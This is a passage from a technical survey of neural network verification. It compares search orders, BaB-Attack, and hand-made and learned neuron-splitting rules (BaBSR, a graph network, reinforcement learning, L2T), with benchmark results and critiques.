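The Oliva team chose each ε so that the breadth-first verifier had to split at least once. Most of the search trees had between 50 and 1,000 subproblems. Greedy Oliva solved 539 of 690 queries and the annealing variant solved 510, compared with 343 for NeuralSAT, 307 for α,β-CROWN and 276 for the breadth-first verifier.

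| Network | Queries | Breadth first | NeuralSAT | Greedy Oliva | Annealing | Median speed-up of greedy Oliva over breadth first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers | 100 | 96 | 99 | 95 | 99 | 1.04 |
| Digits, four layers | 78 | 65 | 54 | 67 | 53 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 70 | 154 | 159 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 65 | 131 | 112 | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 92 | 87 | 2.80 |

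The largest speed-up on a single query was 81 times, and the overall median was 2.2 times. On non-robust queries that both tools solved, greedy Oliva had a median speed-up of about 2.5 times on the base photograph network and about 3 times on the deep one. On robust queries, it took about as long as breadth-first search. The overall median for the base network is higher than either figure, presumably because it includes queries on which the breadth-first verifier ran out of time.

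On the two networks with results broken down by outcome, ABONN was faster on non-robust queries. On robust queries, it was faster on the deep photograph network but no different in speed on the smaller digit network.

Breadth-first search is a weak baseline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* that neural network verifiers typically split the subproblem with the worst bound first. Greedy Oliva does nearly the same, so much of its lead over breadth-first search may be an advantage that other verifiers already had. The comparison with α,β-CROWN does not settle this, because that tool is designed for GPUs and neither team lists a GPU in its test machine.

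It is also unclear how many of the extra counterexamples PGD would have found in seconds, since neither ABONN nor Oliva runs an attack before the search. Greedy Oliva solved 226 queries that NeuralSAT did not, even though NeuralSAT started with a random attack. This suggests that a quick attack would have missed some of the counterexamples, but Zhang, Bandara and colleagues do not say how many of the 226 queries were robust and so had no counterexample.

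### BaB-Attack: the verifier's search as an attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues built BaB-Attack for queries that neither gradient attacks nor verifiers can settle. It searches the neurons' on-off patterns for counterexamples, rather than searching the input region. They argue that splitting the subproblem with the worst bound first makes the search tree wide but shallow, and that counterexamples are easiest to find near the bottom of the tree, where most neurons are fixed.

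BaB-Attack starts with a pool of near-counterexamples, which are inputs that the network classifies correctly by only a small margin. It finds the first ones with a variant of PGD that uses diverse starting points. It then runs two searches in parallel, one on a GPU and one on the CPU, and both add their best results to the pool.

The GPU search goes down the tree eight levels at a time, splitting each subproblem into 256, which α,β-CROWN bounds in large batches. BaB-Attack discards those with a positive bound and draws a fixed number of the others at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−0.1 · bound). A subproblem with a bound of −30 is about seven times as likely to be drawn as one with a bound of −10, but one with −2 is only 1.1 times as likely as one with −1. The search then splits the selected subproblems for another eight levels.

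Long before it reaches the bottom of the search tree, BaB-Attack passes its most promising subproblems to Gurobi as small MILPs. To make them even smaller, it "dives", fixing more neurons without trying their other states. It fixes the neurons that have the same state in every near-counterexample in the pool, on the assumption that a real counterexample will share these states. If five of eight undecided neurons have the same state throughout the pool, fixing them reduces the possible patterns from 256 to 8.

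The search on the processor starts from the bottom of the tree. It takes a near-counterexample with its full on-off pattern, frees the neurons whose states differ across the pool, keeps the rest fixed, and uses Gurobi to find the lowest margin. This is called large neighbourhood search because one MILP covers every combination of the freed neurons' states. Running PGD again from the same point did not help, since PGD had already optimised these inputs.

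A counterexample from either search is valid if it also violates the property on the real network. A failed search doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the random selection and the dives both skip parts of the region. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that backtracking could make the GPU search complete, but they chose speed instead.

BaB-Attack was tested on images for which earlier attacks had found no adversarial example and α,β-CROWN had failed to prove robustness. The earlier attacks were two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The comparison method gave the whole MILP to Gurobi, and both methods had a limit of one hour per image. Times are averages over the images on which each method finished.

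| Network | ε | Hard images | Gurobi alone | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits A | 0.3 | 47 | 20 in 66 s | 20 in 36 s |
| Digits B | 0.3 | 616 | 20 in 2,210 s | 32 in 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3 in 989 s | 3 in 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1 in 867 s | 1 in 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 3 in 1,852 s | 6 in 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 in 938 s | 26 in 66 s |

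BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of the 3,200 images, Gurobi for 56, and Square, the best of six other attacks, for seven. No one knows how many of the remaining images have counterexamples, so the 88 could be most of the images that have one or only a small fraction of them.

Following the bounds contributed less than the pool did. On Digits B, the search down the tree found 4 counterexamples when it chose subproblems at random and 6 when it used the bounds. Adding dives raised this to 10, while adding neighbourhood search instead raised it to 31. With all the parts together, the search found 32. On Digits A, using the bounds raised the number from 8 to 16, dives added nothing, and neighbourhood search brought it to 20.

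BaB-Attack often takes minutes where PGD takes seconds, so it makes sense only after faster attacks have failed. Zhang's slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, list it as part of α,β-CROWN.

### Whether reordering is free on robust queries

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues claim that Oliva's reordering does not make verification slower when there is no counterexample, because it changes only the order of the subproblems. The number of subproblems does stay the same if the bound and the choice of neuron depend only on the subproblem itself. Each subproblem then splits in the same way whatever the order, so every order produces the same tree on a robust network.

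ABONN and Oliva meet this condition as published, since their splitting rule receives only the current subproblem. Yet ABONN was faster than breadth-first search on the robust queries of the deep photograph network. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the new search order led the splitting rule to choose better neurons. Their published algorithm does not allow this, so either their code shares information between branches or the two tools differed in more than search order.

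Some verifiers share information between branches. As Bunel and colleagues explain, Reluplex and Planet use conflict analysis, which uses closed branches to learn combinations of splits that cannot lead to a counterexample. The solver can then skip any such combination when it recurs, whatever the settings of the other neurons. The number of subproblems therefore depends on the search order even for a robust network, and an order designed to find counterexamples may delay learning the most useful combinations.

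The search order also affects memory use. In a full tree with 20 levels of splits, depth-first search has at most 21 subproblems waiting at once, while breadth-first search can have about a million. Storing a lower and an upper bound for each of 6,244 neurons in single precision takes about 50 kB per subproblem, so breadth-first search can need about 52 GB. A search that follows the scores can come close to either extreme, depending on how often it switches branches.

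The order can slow down non-robust queries too, if the scores rank the wrong branches first. On one query about the four-layer digit network, greedy Oliva took about 50 times as long as breadth-first search, and across all networks it failed on eight queries that breadth-first search solved. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues do not report whether these queries were robust.

On a GPU, the search order matters less because the verifier examines many subproblems at once. The algorithm in *Beta-CROWN* (2021) takes a batch of subproblems from the list, splits each one and bounds all the halves together. α,β-CROWN can split the input region instead of neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes dividing the region into tens of thousands of pieces and bounding them in parallel.

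If a batch holds eight subproblems, breadth-first search finishes the eight-leaf tree in four rounds, whether or not the network is robust. A search that splits one subproblem at a time also needs four rounds with perfect guidance toward a violation, but it needs eight if the network is robust. ABONN and Oliva split one at a time, so on a GPU they could be much slower on robust queries even with an identical tree. Choosing the highest-scoring subproblems for each batch would avoid most of this slowdown, and the order would then matter only when more subproblems are waiting than the batch can hold.

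## Choosing which neuron to split: fixed scores, graph networks and reinforcement learning

A better choice of neurons to split can shrink the whole search tree, even on a robust network, where a better search order saves nothing. In the running example with margin 1.7 − ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), the verifier needed three bound computations when it split h2 first and five when it split h1 first. As with Charon's learned policy, a poor choice wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, so a verifier can use any rule, including a trained model, that saves more time than it takes to run.

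### Strong branching

The most thorough rule is strong branching. The verifier tries a split on every unstable neuron, computes a lower bound on the margin for both halves, and keeps the neuron with the largest improvement. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, measure the improvement as

m = (min(B1, 0) + min(B2, 0) − 2B) / (−2B).

Here B is the bound before the split, which is negative, and B1 and B2 are the bounds on the two halves. The measure is 0 if the split changes nothing and 1 if it proves both halves safe. Bounds above zero count as zero, because raising the bound on a half that is already safe gains nothing.

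In the example, B is −0.1. Splitting h2 gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, so m = 1. Splitting h1 gives 1.42 and −0.1, so m = 0.5. Strong branching picks h2, but trying both neurons takes four bound computations. Including the initial computation for the whole square, the total is five, the same as if the verifier had split h1 first.

The rule is far too slow on larger networks. Lu and Kumar used a classifier of small colour photographs with 3,172 ReLUs, of which about 1,300 are unstable in a typical subproblem. Trying about 140 of these took roughly 200 s. At that rate, trying all of them would take about half an hour per split, and a hard query needs hundreds or thousands of splits.

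### Hand-made scores

Bunel and colleagues designed a score called BaBSR that estimates the improvement without computing any new bounds. It uses numbers that bound propagation produces anyway. For an unstable neuron with range [l, u], let a = u/(u − l) be the slope of the triangle's upper side, c the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum, and g the rate at which the margin falls as the neuron's output rises. Then

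score = | min(a·g·c, (a − 1)·g·c) − u·l/(u − l) · max(g, 0) |.

The last term is the widest gap in the triangle relaxation, weighted by the neuron's effect on the margin. A split removes this gap. The two values inside the minimum are how much the constant's contribution to the bound changes when the neuron is inactive and when it is active, and the minimum takes the worse one. The verifier splits the neuron with the highest score. One backward pass gives the scores of all neurons, however many are unstable.

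BaBSR is fast because it ignores how a split changes the terms from earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues justify this by observing that the remaining terms usually dominate when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes. In the running example, however, this shortcut gives the good split and the bad split the same score of 0.2, because both neurons have g = 1, a gap of 0.32 and a minimum of −0.12.

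For each neuron, the constant part of the bound rises by 0.2 in the worse half. When h1 is active, the input-dependent part falls by 0.2 and cancels this gain, but it doesn't fall when h2 is inactive. Including the change in the input-dependent part would take up to two more backward passes for every neuron.

Bunel and colleagues also found that splitting in a convolutional layer with mostly zero weights rarely improves the bound much, so BaBSR avoids the sparsest such layer until the scores in the other layers are small. When all scores are close to zero, they are unreliable, and Bunel and colleagues suggest choosing a neuron at random, with a preference for those other layers.

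Despite these gaps, the score is still the default in many verifiers, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026). A later rule, Filtered Smart Branching, combines it with strong branching. According to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), this rule uses scores that are quick to compute to shortlist a few neurons in each layer, then computes bounds for both halves of each candidate split. It gives priority to splits that improve both halves. In the running example, it would shortlist both neurons, and the computed bounds would break the tie in favour of h2.

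### NSSE: picking neurons for joint constraints

A verifier can also tighten the relaxation around a neuron instead of splitting it. The triangle relaxation treats every neuron separately, whereas a multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints on several neurons at once. In the running example, the outputs of the two hidden neurons never add up to more than 1.6. Adding this constraint raises the lower bound on the margin to 0.1, which proves robustness without a split.

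Computing such constraints for every group of neurons takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons. They choose these with NSSE (Neuron Selection with Symbolic Expressions), which they adapted from a splitting rule. NSSE fixes an unstable neuron in each of its states in turn and derives linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output. It combines the bounds over the states and scores the neuron by the average range they leave for the output. It then takes the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score. Shmuel and Katz stop at three neurons because the number of joint constraints grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

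They added the method to the verifier Marabou and ran it on 344 robustness queries about digit classifiers, most of them with variants of ReLU. Marabou solved 301 queries with the selected constraints and 202 without them. It solved only 94 when it computed joint constraints for nearly all neurons, because many runs exceeded the time limit of almost four hours.

The experiment shows that a few joint constraints can be better than none or very many, but it does not test NSSE itself, which would require a comparison with two or three neurons chosen in another way. The results also do not show whether NSSE would work as a splitting rule. A high score marks a neuron that leaves a wide output range even when its state is fixed, whereas a good split should narrow that range.

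### A graph network that imitates strong branching

Lu and Kumar trained a model to predict which neuron strong branching would choose. This is imitation learning, in which a model learns from examples of an expert's decisions. Earlier rules learned for general mixed-integer solvers also imitate strong branching, but they don't use a neural network's layer structure.

The model is a graph neural network, which computes a list of numbers for each node of a graph by combining information from neighbouring nodes. The graph here is the verified network itself. Its nodes are the inputs, hidden neurons and output, and its edges carry the network's weights. The model chooses a neuron as follows:

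1. Collect the features of each node. For an unstable neuron these are its range, its constant, the gap in its triangle, its values in the solution of the relaxed linear program, and its dual values, which measure how much the bound would change if a constraint were loosened slightly.
2. Go through the network from input to output. Update each node's 64 numbers using its own features and the weighted numbers from the layer before. An inactive neuron blocks what arrives, an active one passes it on, and an unstable one scales it by u/(u − l).
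3. Go back from output to input, updating each node from the layer after it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once.
5. Turn each unstable neuron's 64 numbers into a score and split the neuron with the highest score.

The forward pass captures how loose the relaxation is at each neuron, which depends on the layers before it. The backward pass captures how a split would affect the relaxation in later layers. All neurons share the same update functions, so a trained model can run on a network with more neurons or layers than those it was trained on.

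Lu and Kumar collected 17,958 training subproblems on the photograph classifier. For each one, they ran strong branching on neurons that BaBSR rated highly and on a random selection covering at least 5 percent of every layer. To reach different stages of the search with little computation, they often let a fast rule make up to ten splits before running strong branching.

Many neurons give nearly the same improvement, so learning their exact order would be wasted effort. Lu and Kumar therefore sorted the neurons into ten classes by m. The training loss penalises any pair of neurons from different classes unless the one from the better class scores at least 1 higher.

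One bad choice tends to lead to another, because the two halves have almost the same features as the subproblem they came from. As a safeguard, the verifier checks m after every choice. If m is below 0.2, it runs BaBSR to choose a neuron, computes the bounds for that split too, and keeps the better of the two. On the base network, the verifier ran BaBSR for 6.6 percent of the choices on average, but for 65 percent on one query. The safeguard catches only very poor choices. In the running example, splitting h1 gives m = 0.5, so the verifier would keep that split even though splitting h2 is better.

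Lu and Kumar also tested a version that keeps learning during verification. It adjusts the model by one small step when BaBSR's choice beats the model's in the same way at least twice.

### What the graph network saved

The following results are from 2019. All the test queries were robust or unresolved within the time limit, so the results measure performance at proving robustness, not at finding counterexamples. Lu and Kumar called a query easy if BaBSR solved it within 800 s, medium if it took 800 to 2,400 s, and hard if it took longer. The time limit was one hour for the base network and two hours for the wide and deep networks, which have about twice as many ReLUs.

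| Test set | Queries | Time: BaBSR | Time: graph network | Time: still learning | Branches: BaBSR | Branches: graph network | Branches: still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 467 | 545 s | 273 s | 209 s | 579 | 286 | 253 |
| Base, medium | 773 | 1,370 s | 592 s | 556 s | 1,405 | 583 | 502 |
| Base, hard | 426 | 3,128 s | 1,577 s | 1,369 s | 2,494 | 995 | 814 |
| Wide | 300 | 4,137 s | 2,368 s | 2,179 s | 843 | 387 | 354 |
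| Deep | 250 | 4,016 s | 2,309 s | 2,220 s | 417 | 209 | 199 |

The times are averages over all queries, and the branch counts over only the queries that every method solved. On the hard set, BaBSR timed out on 41 percent of queries, the graph network on 22 percent and the version that kept learning on 18 percent.

BaBSR never timed out on the other four sets, because Lu and Kumar built those sets from queries it had solved. But they also looked for distances ε at which BaBSR was slow. Queries chosen because they are slow under one rule are likely to be somewhat faster under another, so this selection may exaggerate the graph network's advantage.

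The linear programs took most of the time. On the base network, the model took 0.02 s to choose a neuron, while one linear program took about 1.1 s. The best verifiers of 2026 compute bounds for many subproblems at once on a GPU, so the model could take a much larger share of their running time. These verifiers may also lack the linear-program solutions that the model uses as features. Lu and Kumar retrained the model without these features and tested it on 260 queries. On the hard queries, it needed 968 branches, compared with 773 for the full model and 1,931 for BaBSR, so it kept about five sixths of the full model's saving over BaBSR.

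### Reinforcement learning for many queries on related networks

Imitating strong branching has a limit, because strong branching looks only one split ahead, and a split with a modest immediate gain may lead to a smaller tree later. Reinforcement learning addresses this by training a model, called an agent, on the long-term consequences of its actions. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use it when an engineer checks many related queries on the same network, so the agent can apply what it learned from the first few to the rest.

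At each step, the agent receives a description of the current subproblem. For each candidate neuron, the description includes its range, whether its state is fixed, and its scores from several hand-made rules, including BaBSR. It also includes the depth in the tree, the number of splits so far and the number of neurons whose state is still open. The agent then chooses an open neuron and one of its two states, active or inactive.

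A fixed penalty for each split did not guide the agent well enough. Swisa and Katz instead wait until the verifier has settled everything below a split and then assign

reward = −(splits made in that part of the tree) / (2ᵏ − 1),

where k is the number of open neurons before the split. The denominator is the largest number of splits that part could need. In the running example k is 2, so the denominator is 3. Splitting h2 settles the query with one split and earns −1/3, while splitting h1 leads to a second split and earns −2/3.

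The reward differs much less between good and bad choices when many neurons are open. With k = 30 the denominator is about a billion, so a choice that leads to a thousand splits and one that leads to nearly a million both get a reward between −0.001 and 0. Near the top of the tree, where choices matter most, the agent probably learns more from the examples described next than from the reward.

Swisa and Katz trained the agent with Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations. In this method, a neural network estimates the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. Starting from random choices used too much computation and brought no gain, so they first recorded the splits made by existing rules. The agent trained on these recordings for 5,000 steps, with an extra loss term that pushed the value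 of the recorded action above the others. It then trained on its own choices for 40,000 steps, while the weight of the extra term gradually fell.

Swisa and Katz built the agent into Marabou and trained a separate agent for each of two sets of queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The first set checks four safety properties on each of 45 networks. The second checks robustness around 1,000 inputs of a single network at three distances. They compared the agent with BaBSR and two other rules, Polarity and Pseudo-Impact. Polarity prioritizes neurons whose range is balanced around zero, and Pseudo-Impact prioritizes those whose earlier splits had a large effect. All four methods used Pseudo-Impact for the first three levels of the tree, and each query had a one-hour limit.

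| Rule | Safety: timeouts | Safety: average time | Safety: iterations | Robustness: timeouts | Robustness: average time | Robustness: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 23 of 170 | 693 s | 839,000 | 122 of 2,970 | 328 s | 236,000 |
| Polarity | 27 | 771 s | 795,000 | 144 | 349 s | 223,000 |
| BaBSR | 25 | 776 s | 779,000 | 176 | 377 s | 266,000 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 63 | 1,347 s | 1,184,000 | 563 | 750 s | 733,000 |

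Swisa and Katz report time savings of 5.88 to 56.20 percent. The highest figure is relative to Pseudo-Impact, by far the slowest rule. Compared with Polarity, the fastest fixed rule on both sets, the agent saved 10 percent on the safety queries and 6 percent on the robustness queries.

The paper also claims a substantial reduction in iterations of the solver's main loop, but the table supports this only in part. The agent used 5 to 6 percent more iterations than Polarity on both sets, and 8 percent more than BaBSR on the safety queries. These averages include runs that timed out, so they partly reflect how many iterations fit into an hour. Counting splits only on queries that all the rules solved would show whether the agent makes the tree smaller.

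The saving may come from only a few queries. On the safety set, the agent took about 13,400 s less in total than Polarity and had four fewer timeouts, which can save up to 14,400 s. This fits Swisa and Katz's observation that the agent performs much like the best fixed rule on easy queries and better on hard ones.

### Transfer to other networks and the time spent on training

Lu and Kumar trained the graph network only on the base network, but it still halved the number of branches on the larger wide and deep networks. However, all three networks classify the same kind of photograph and were trained with the same method. When Lu and Kumar applied the graph network to 20 queries about handwritten digits, BaBSR did better on every one.

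A graph network trained on digits beat BaBSR on digits, though by less on the larger networks. On the wide digit network, it reduced the average number of branches from 400 to 323. On the smallest digit network, with 1,226 ReLUs, Gurobi was faster than both, solving the whole MILP in 411 s on average, compared with 623 s for the graph network and 878 s for BaBSR.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning agent is narrower. The agent trained on about 5 percent of the queries, which is nine or ten for the safety set, so it saw at most ten of the 45 networks during training. It worked on networks it had not trained on, but all 45 are the same size and belong to the same collision-avoidance system. Swisa and Katz leave transfer to other architectures and input sizes for future work.

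The verification times above exclude training. Labelling the graph network's 23,881 training and validation subproblems took roughly 200 s each, or about 1,330 hours in total on a single processor core. Over all 2,216 photograph queries in the first table, the graph network saved about 650 hours compared with BaBSR. At that average saving, recovering the labelling time would take about 4,500 queries.

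The reinforcement-learning agent saved less time per query but made up for its training time sooner. Training took about two hours. Compared with Polarity, the agent saved an average of 79 s per safety query and 21 s per robustness query, so it would recover the training time after about 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries. These estimates exclude the preliminary experiments Swisa and Katz ran to choose the training settings.

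Rules that need no training avoid both problems. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* describes Filtered Smart Branching as strongly competitive with Lu and Kumar's model "without its training costs". *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* explains that learned rules are hard to compare with general-purpose ones because they need offline training and depend on the training data. It also suggests using a learned rule to choose the shortlist and then computing bounds for the candidates. The computed bounds would filter out many of the rule's mistakes on unfamiliar networks, but could not recover a good neuron that the rule had left off the list.

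## A recurrent network that chooses which neurons to treat exactly

The learned rules of Lu and Kumar and of Swisa and Katz choose splits for a verifier's own branch-and-bound search. A verifier can also leave the search to a general MILP solver and choose only which neurons receive binary variables. L2T (short for "learning to tighten"), presented by Xue and colleagues in 2022, uses a recurrent neural network to make this choice. A recurrent network applies the same computation repeatedly and carries results from one step to the next. L2T verifies ordinary feed-forward ReLU classifiers, and the recurrent network only picks neurons and takes no part in the proof.

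L2T solves programs that lie between the full MILP and the triangle relaxation. A chosen set T of neurons keeps the exact binary encoding, and all other unstable neurons use the triangle relaxation. Xue and colleagues call this the semi-planet relaxation.

Let J(T) be the minimum of such a program. Adding a neuron to T can only remove feasible points, so J(T) never falls as T grows. As with any relaxation, a positive J(T) proves robustness.

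### One output for all rival labels

L2T appends layers that compute the smallest margin over all rival labels, so that a single MILP covers every rival. One linear layer subtracts each rival's score from the correct label's score. Further layers then compare the margins in pairs, using

min(a, b) = ½ · [ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)].

This works because ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) equals a + b, and ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) equals |a − b|. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, the formula gives ½ · (0.3 − 0 − 0.7 − 0) = −0.2.

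Ten labels give nine margins, and each round of comparisons roughly halves the number of values, to five, three, two and then one. This takes four layers and eight comparisons, which use 32 ReLUs in total. Six more ReLUs carry forward the values that have no partner in a round, since any value v equals ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v).

The printed formula for the subtraction layer needs two corrections. It subtracts the correct label's score from itself, which adds a margin that is always zero, so the minimum could never be positive unless an implementation drops that row. The formula also includes an activation function, which must leave the values unchanged here because a ReLU would turn every negative margin into zero and hide the counterexamples.

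Combining the rivals can loosen the relaxation, because the extra ReLUs may be unstable too. Suppose two margins a and b can independently take any value between 1 and 3. Checking them separately gives a lower bound of 1 for each, which proves robustness. In the combined network, a − b ranges over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs that compute |a − b| are unstable. If both are relaxed with triangles, their outputs can add up to 2 even when a = b = 1, and the bound on the smaller margin drops to ½ · (1 + 1 − 2) = 0. L2T would need a binary variable for one of these ReLUs to raise the bound to 0.5 and prove robustness, while the separate checks need no binary variables.

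### Solving, testing and adding one neuron at a time

With the extra layers in place, L2T proceeds as follows:

1. Start with T empty, so that every unstable ReLU has a triangle.
2. Solve the program for T. This gives the minimum J(T) and the input x* at which the program reaches it.
3. If J(T) is above zero, return "robust".
4. Otherwise run the real network on x*. If the smallest margin there is zero or below, return "not robust".
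5. If it is positive, let the recurrent network score the neurons that still have triangles. Add the one with the highest score to T and return to step 2.

The published algorithm stops in step 4 only if the margin is strictly negative, so it would never stop on a network whose true minimum is zero. The version above therefore counts zero as a violation.

In the robust variant of the running example, the margin is 1.7 − ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2). The first program has a minimum of −0.1 and yields no counterexample, so L2T has to choose a neuron to treat exactly. Adding a binary variable for h2 raises the minimum to 0.1 and completes the proof. If L2T chose h1 instead, the minimum would stay at −0.1 and it would have to add a binary variable for h2 in the next round.

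Each round that doesn't return an answer adds one neuron to T, so with n unstable neurons, L2T solves at most n + 1 programs. The last possible program is the full MILP, which represents the network exactly. The smallest margin at x* then equals J(T), so step 3 or step 4 returns an answer.

On the hardest queries, L2T thus solves all the smaller programs and then the full MILP, which it was designed to avoid. If a program with k binary variables takes up to 2ᵏ linear programs, the total is at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, less than twice the 2ⁿ for the full MILP. The actual overhead can be larger, because solvers rarely come near their worst case and successive programs may take about equally long.

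A "robust" answer also depends on using the right solver output in step 3. A MILP solver that stops early gives the value of the best solution it has found and a lower bound that it has proved, and only the lower bound can be used in that step.

A neuron that L2T puts in T has the exact encoding throughout the program, and the MILP solver decides when to branch on it. A split in a search tree, by contrast, applies to one branch, and the verifier can choose a different neuron in the next branch.

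### How the recurrent network scores the neurons

The recurrent network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder keeps a list of numbers, called features, for every neuron of the verified network. Let M[i] be the table of features for layer i, with one row per neuron. In each round, the encoder updates the tables from the first layer to the last:

new M[i] = F1(Θ, H_i(M[i − 1]), old M[i]).

F1 is a fully connected network with trained weights. Θ describes the current program, including the structure of the verified network, its ReLU neurons and the set T. H_i is the weighted sum the verified network uses to compute layer i from layer i − 1, applied here to the previous layer's features instead of its outputs. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 on two neurons whose first features are 0.3 and 0.5, its first incoming feature is 0.1 plus the neuron's constant.

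The old M[i] comes from the previous round of the loop, so the encoder carries information from one round to the next as well as from layer to layer within a round. The stored features remain useful because adding one neuron to T changes little else in the program.

The decoder, another fully connected network, turns each neuron's features into a score, and the neuron with the highest score joins T. Both work through the network layer by layer, so a trained model can run on larger networks, as the graph network can.

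Unlike Lu and Kumar's graph network, L2T's formula has no backward pass. Θ could still carry information about later layers, but Xue and colleagues do not list the individual numbers it contains.

### Training on the measured effect of each neuron

The model learns from examples in which the effect of every possible choice is known. For a program with a negative minimum J(T), the target score of a neuron x is

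y = (J(T) − min(J(T + x), 0)) / J(T),

where T + x is the set T with x added. If adding x raises the minimum from −4 to −3, the score is (−4 + 3)/(−4) = 0.25. If it raises the minimum above zero, the new value counts as 0 and the score is 1. Neurons already in T score 0.

In the robust variant of the running example, h2 scores 1 and h1 scores 0. Lu and Kumar's measure gives them 1 and 0.5 because it averages the improvement over the neuron's two states. J(T + x) is the minimum over both states, so improving only one of them does not raise the score. The minimum suits L2T, which has a proof only when the bound is positive in both states. But the score measures only the next step, so two neurons that help only in combination can both score 0.

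The training loss has two terms with equal weight. One compares each predicted score d with its target y:

L1 = sum over all neurons of y · |d − y|.

The factor y makes errors on useful neurons count more. Predicting 0.6 for a neuron with target 0.8 adds 0.16, while predicting 0.9 for a neuron with target 0.1 adds only 0.08. A neuron with target 0 adds nothing, whatever its prediction, so this term does not stop the model from giving a useless neuron the highest score.

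The other term spreads out the highest predictions, so that the model separates neurons of similar value:

L2 = (1/r²) · sum over pairs i < j ≤ r of max(s − d_i + d_j, 0).

Here d_i is the i-th highest predicted score, r is 35 and s is 0.04. Predictions of 0.50 and 0.49 are 0.03 closer together than required, so they add 0.03 to the sum. As printed, the formula ranks neurons by their predictions, not their targets, so it widens the gap between two neurons even if they are in the wrong order. Lu and Kumar's loss penalises wrong ordering. L2's spacing can also conflict with L1, since 35 scores at intervals of 0.04 span 1.36, while the targets lie between 0 and 1.

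For training data, Xue and colleagues took 400 CIFAR-10 images and their distances ε from Lu and Kumar's collection, all for the base network with 3,172 ReLUs. For each image, they started with T empty, measured the target score of every relaxed neuron and added the neuron with the best score to T. They repeated this until they had proved robustness, up to 20 times. This gives at most 8,000 programs. They used 70 percent for training and the rest for validation.

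They measured accuracy as the share of the model's top five neurons that are also in the true top five. It reached 71.6 percent on the training set and 63.5 percent on the validation set, or about three neurons out of five. Random picks would reach about 0.4 percent on a program with about 1,300 unstable neurons, which is typical for this network. Without the spreading term, validation accuracy fell to 59.7 percent, so the term helped even though it doesn't use the targets.

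Accuracy may be lower in actual use. Successive programs for one image differ by a single exact neuron, and Xue and colleagues do not say whether they kept all programs for an image on the same side of the data split. The training programs also follow the best choice at every step, whereas L2T must continue after its own mistakes. Hard queries needed 32 exact neurons on average, compared with the 20 steps in the training data.

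Making the labels takes a lot of computation, because each set of scores needs a separate MILP for every relaxed neuron. If each MILP took 1.1 s, as Lu and Kumar's linear programs did, scoring 1,300 neurons would take about 24 minutes, and 8,000 sets of scores would take about 3,200 hours if the programs ran one after another. The MILPs' binary variables would add to this. Lu and Kumar took less than half as long to make their labels, because they tried only some of the neurons in each subproblem. Xue and colleagues report neither their labelling time nor their hardware.

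### Fewer exact neurons, by a small margin

Xue and colleagues tested the choices themselves by comparing four ways of picking neurons on Lu and Kumar's three sets of queries for the base network. The table gives the average number of neurons each method had to treat exactly, over the queries that all four solved.

| Queries | Random | BaBSR | Graph network | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 31.65 | 24.10 | 22.82 | 22.53 |
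| Medium | 60.71 | 38.67 | 27.24 | 24.90 |
| Hard | 122.90 | 48.74 | 35.74 | 31.98 |

L2T needed 1, 9 and 11 percent fewer neurons than the graph network. Removing four binary variables can reduce the worst case sixteenfold, but the gain in practice may be much smaller. The table has no running times, so it does not show how much time the better choices saved.

The comparison also favours L2T because it was trained for this task. BaBSR and the graph network normally choose splits for a search tree, but here they were used to pick neurons for the whole program. BaBSR, which needs no training, still achieved most of the improvement over random selection, reducing the number of exact neurons on the hard queries from 122.90 to 48.74.

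### Running times on the OVAL queries

Xue and colleagues then compared L2T with other complete tools on the OVAL benchmark, which has 100 queries for each of Lu and Kumar's base, wide and deep networks. The limit was one hour per query. Each query involves only one rival label, so the minimum-margin layers have nothing to combine. The table gives average times, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

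| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL | 835.2 s (20%) | 539.4 s (12%) | 258.6 s (4%) |
| Graph network | 662.7 s (15%) | 268.5 s (6%) | 80.8 s (1%) |
| ERAN | 805.9 s (5%) | 607.1 s (7%) | 574.6 s (1%) |
| A.set | 377.3 s (7%) | 162.7 s (3%) | 190.8 s (2%) |
| α,β-CROWN | 711.5 s (15%) | 354.7 s (5%) | 55.9 s (1%) |
| L2T | 442.8 s (9%) | 228.8 s (5%) | 26.1 s (0%) |

OVAL, which shares its name with the benchmark, and A.set both compute bounds on a GPU. A.set also uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle relaxation. ERAN encloses the possible values of each layer in geometric shapes. L2T was the fastest tool on the deep network and second to A.set on the other two networks. Xue and colleagues report that L2T took 37.8, 35.5 and 53.3 percent less time than α,β-CROWN.

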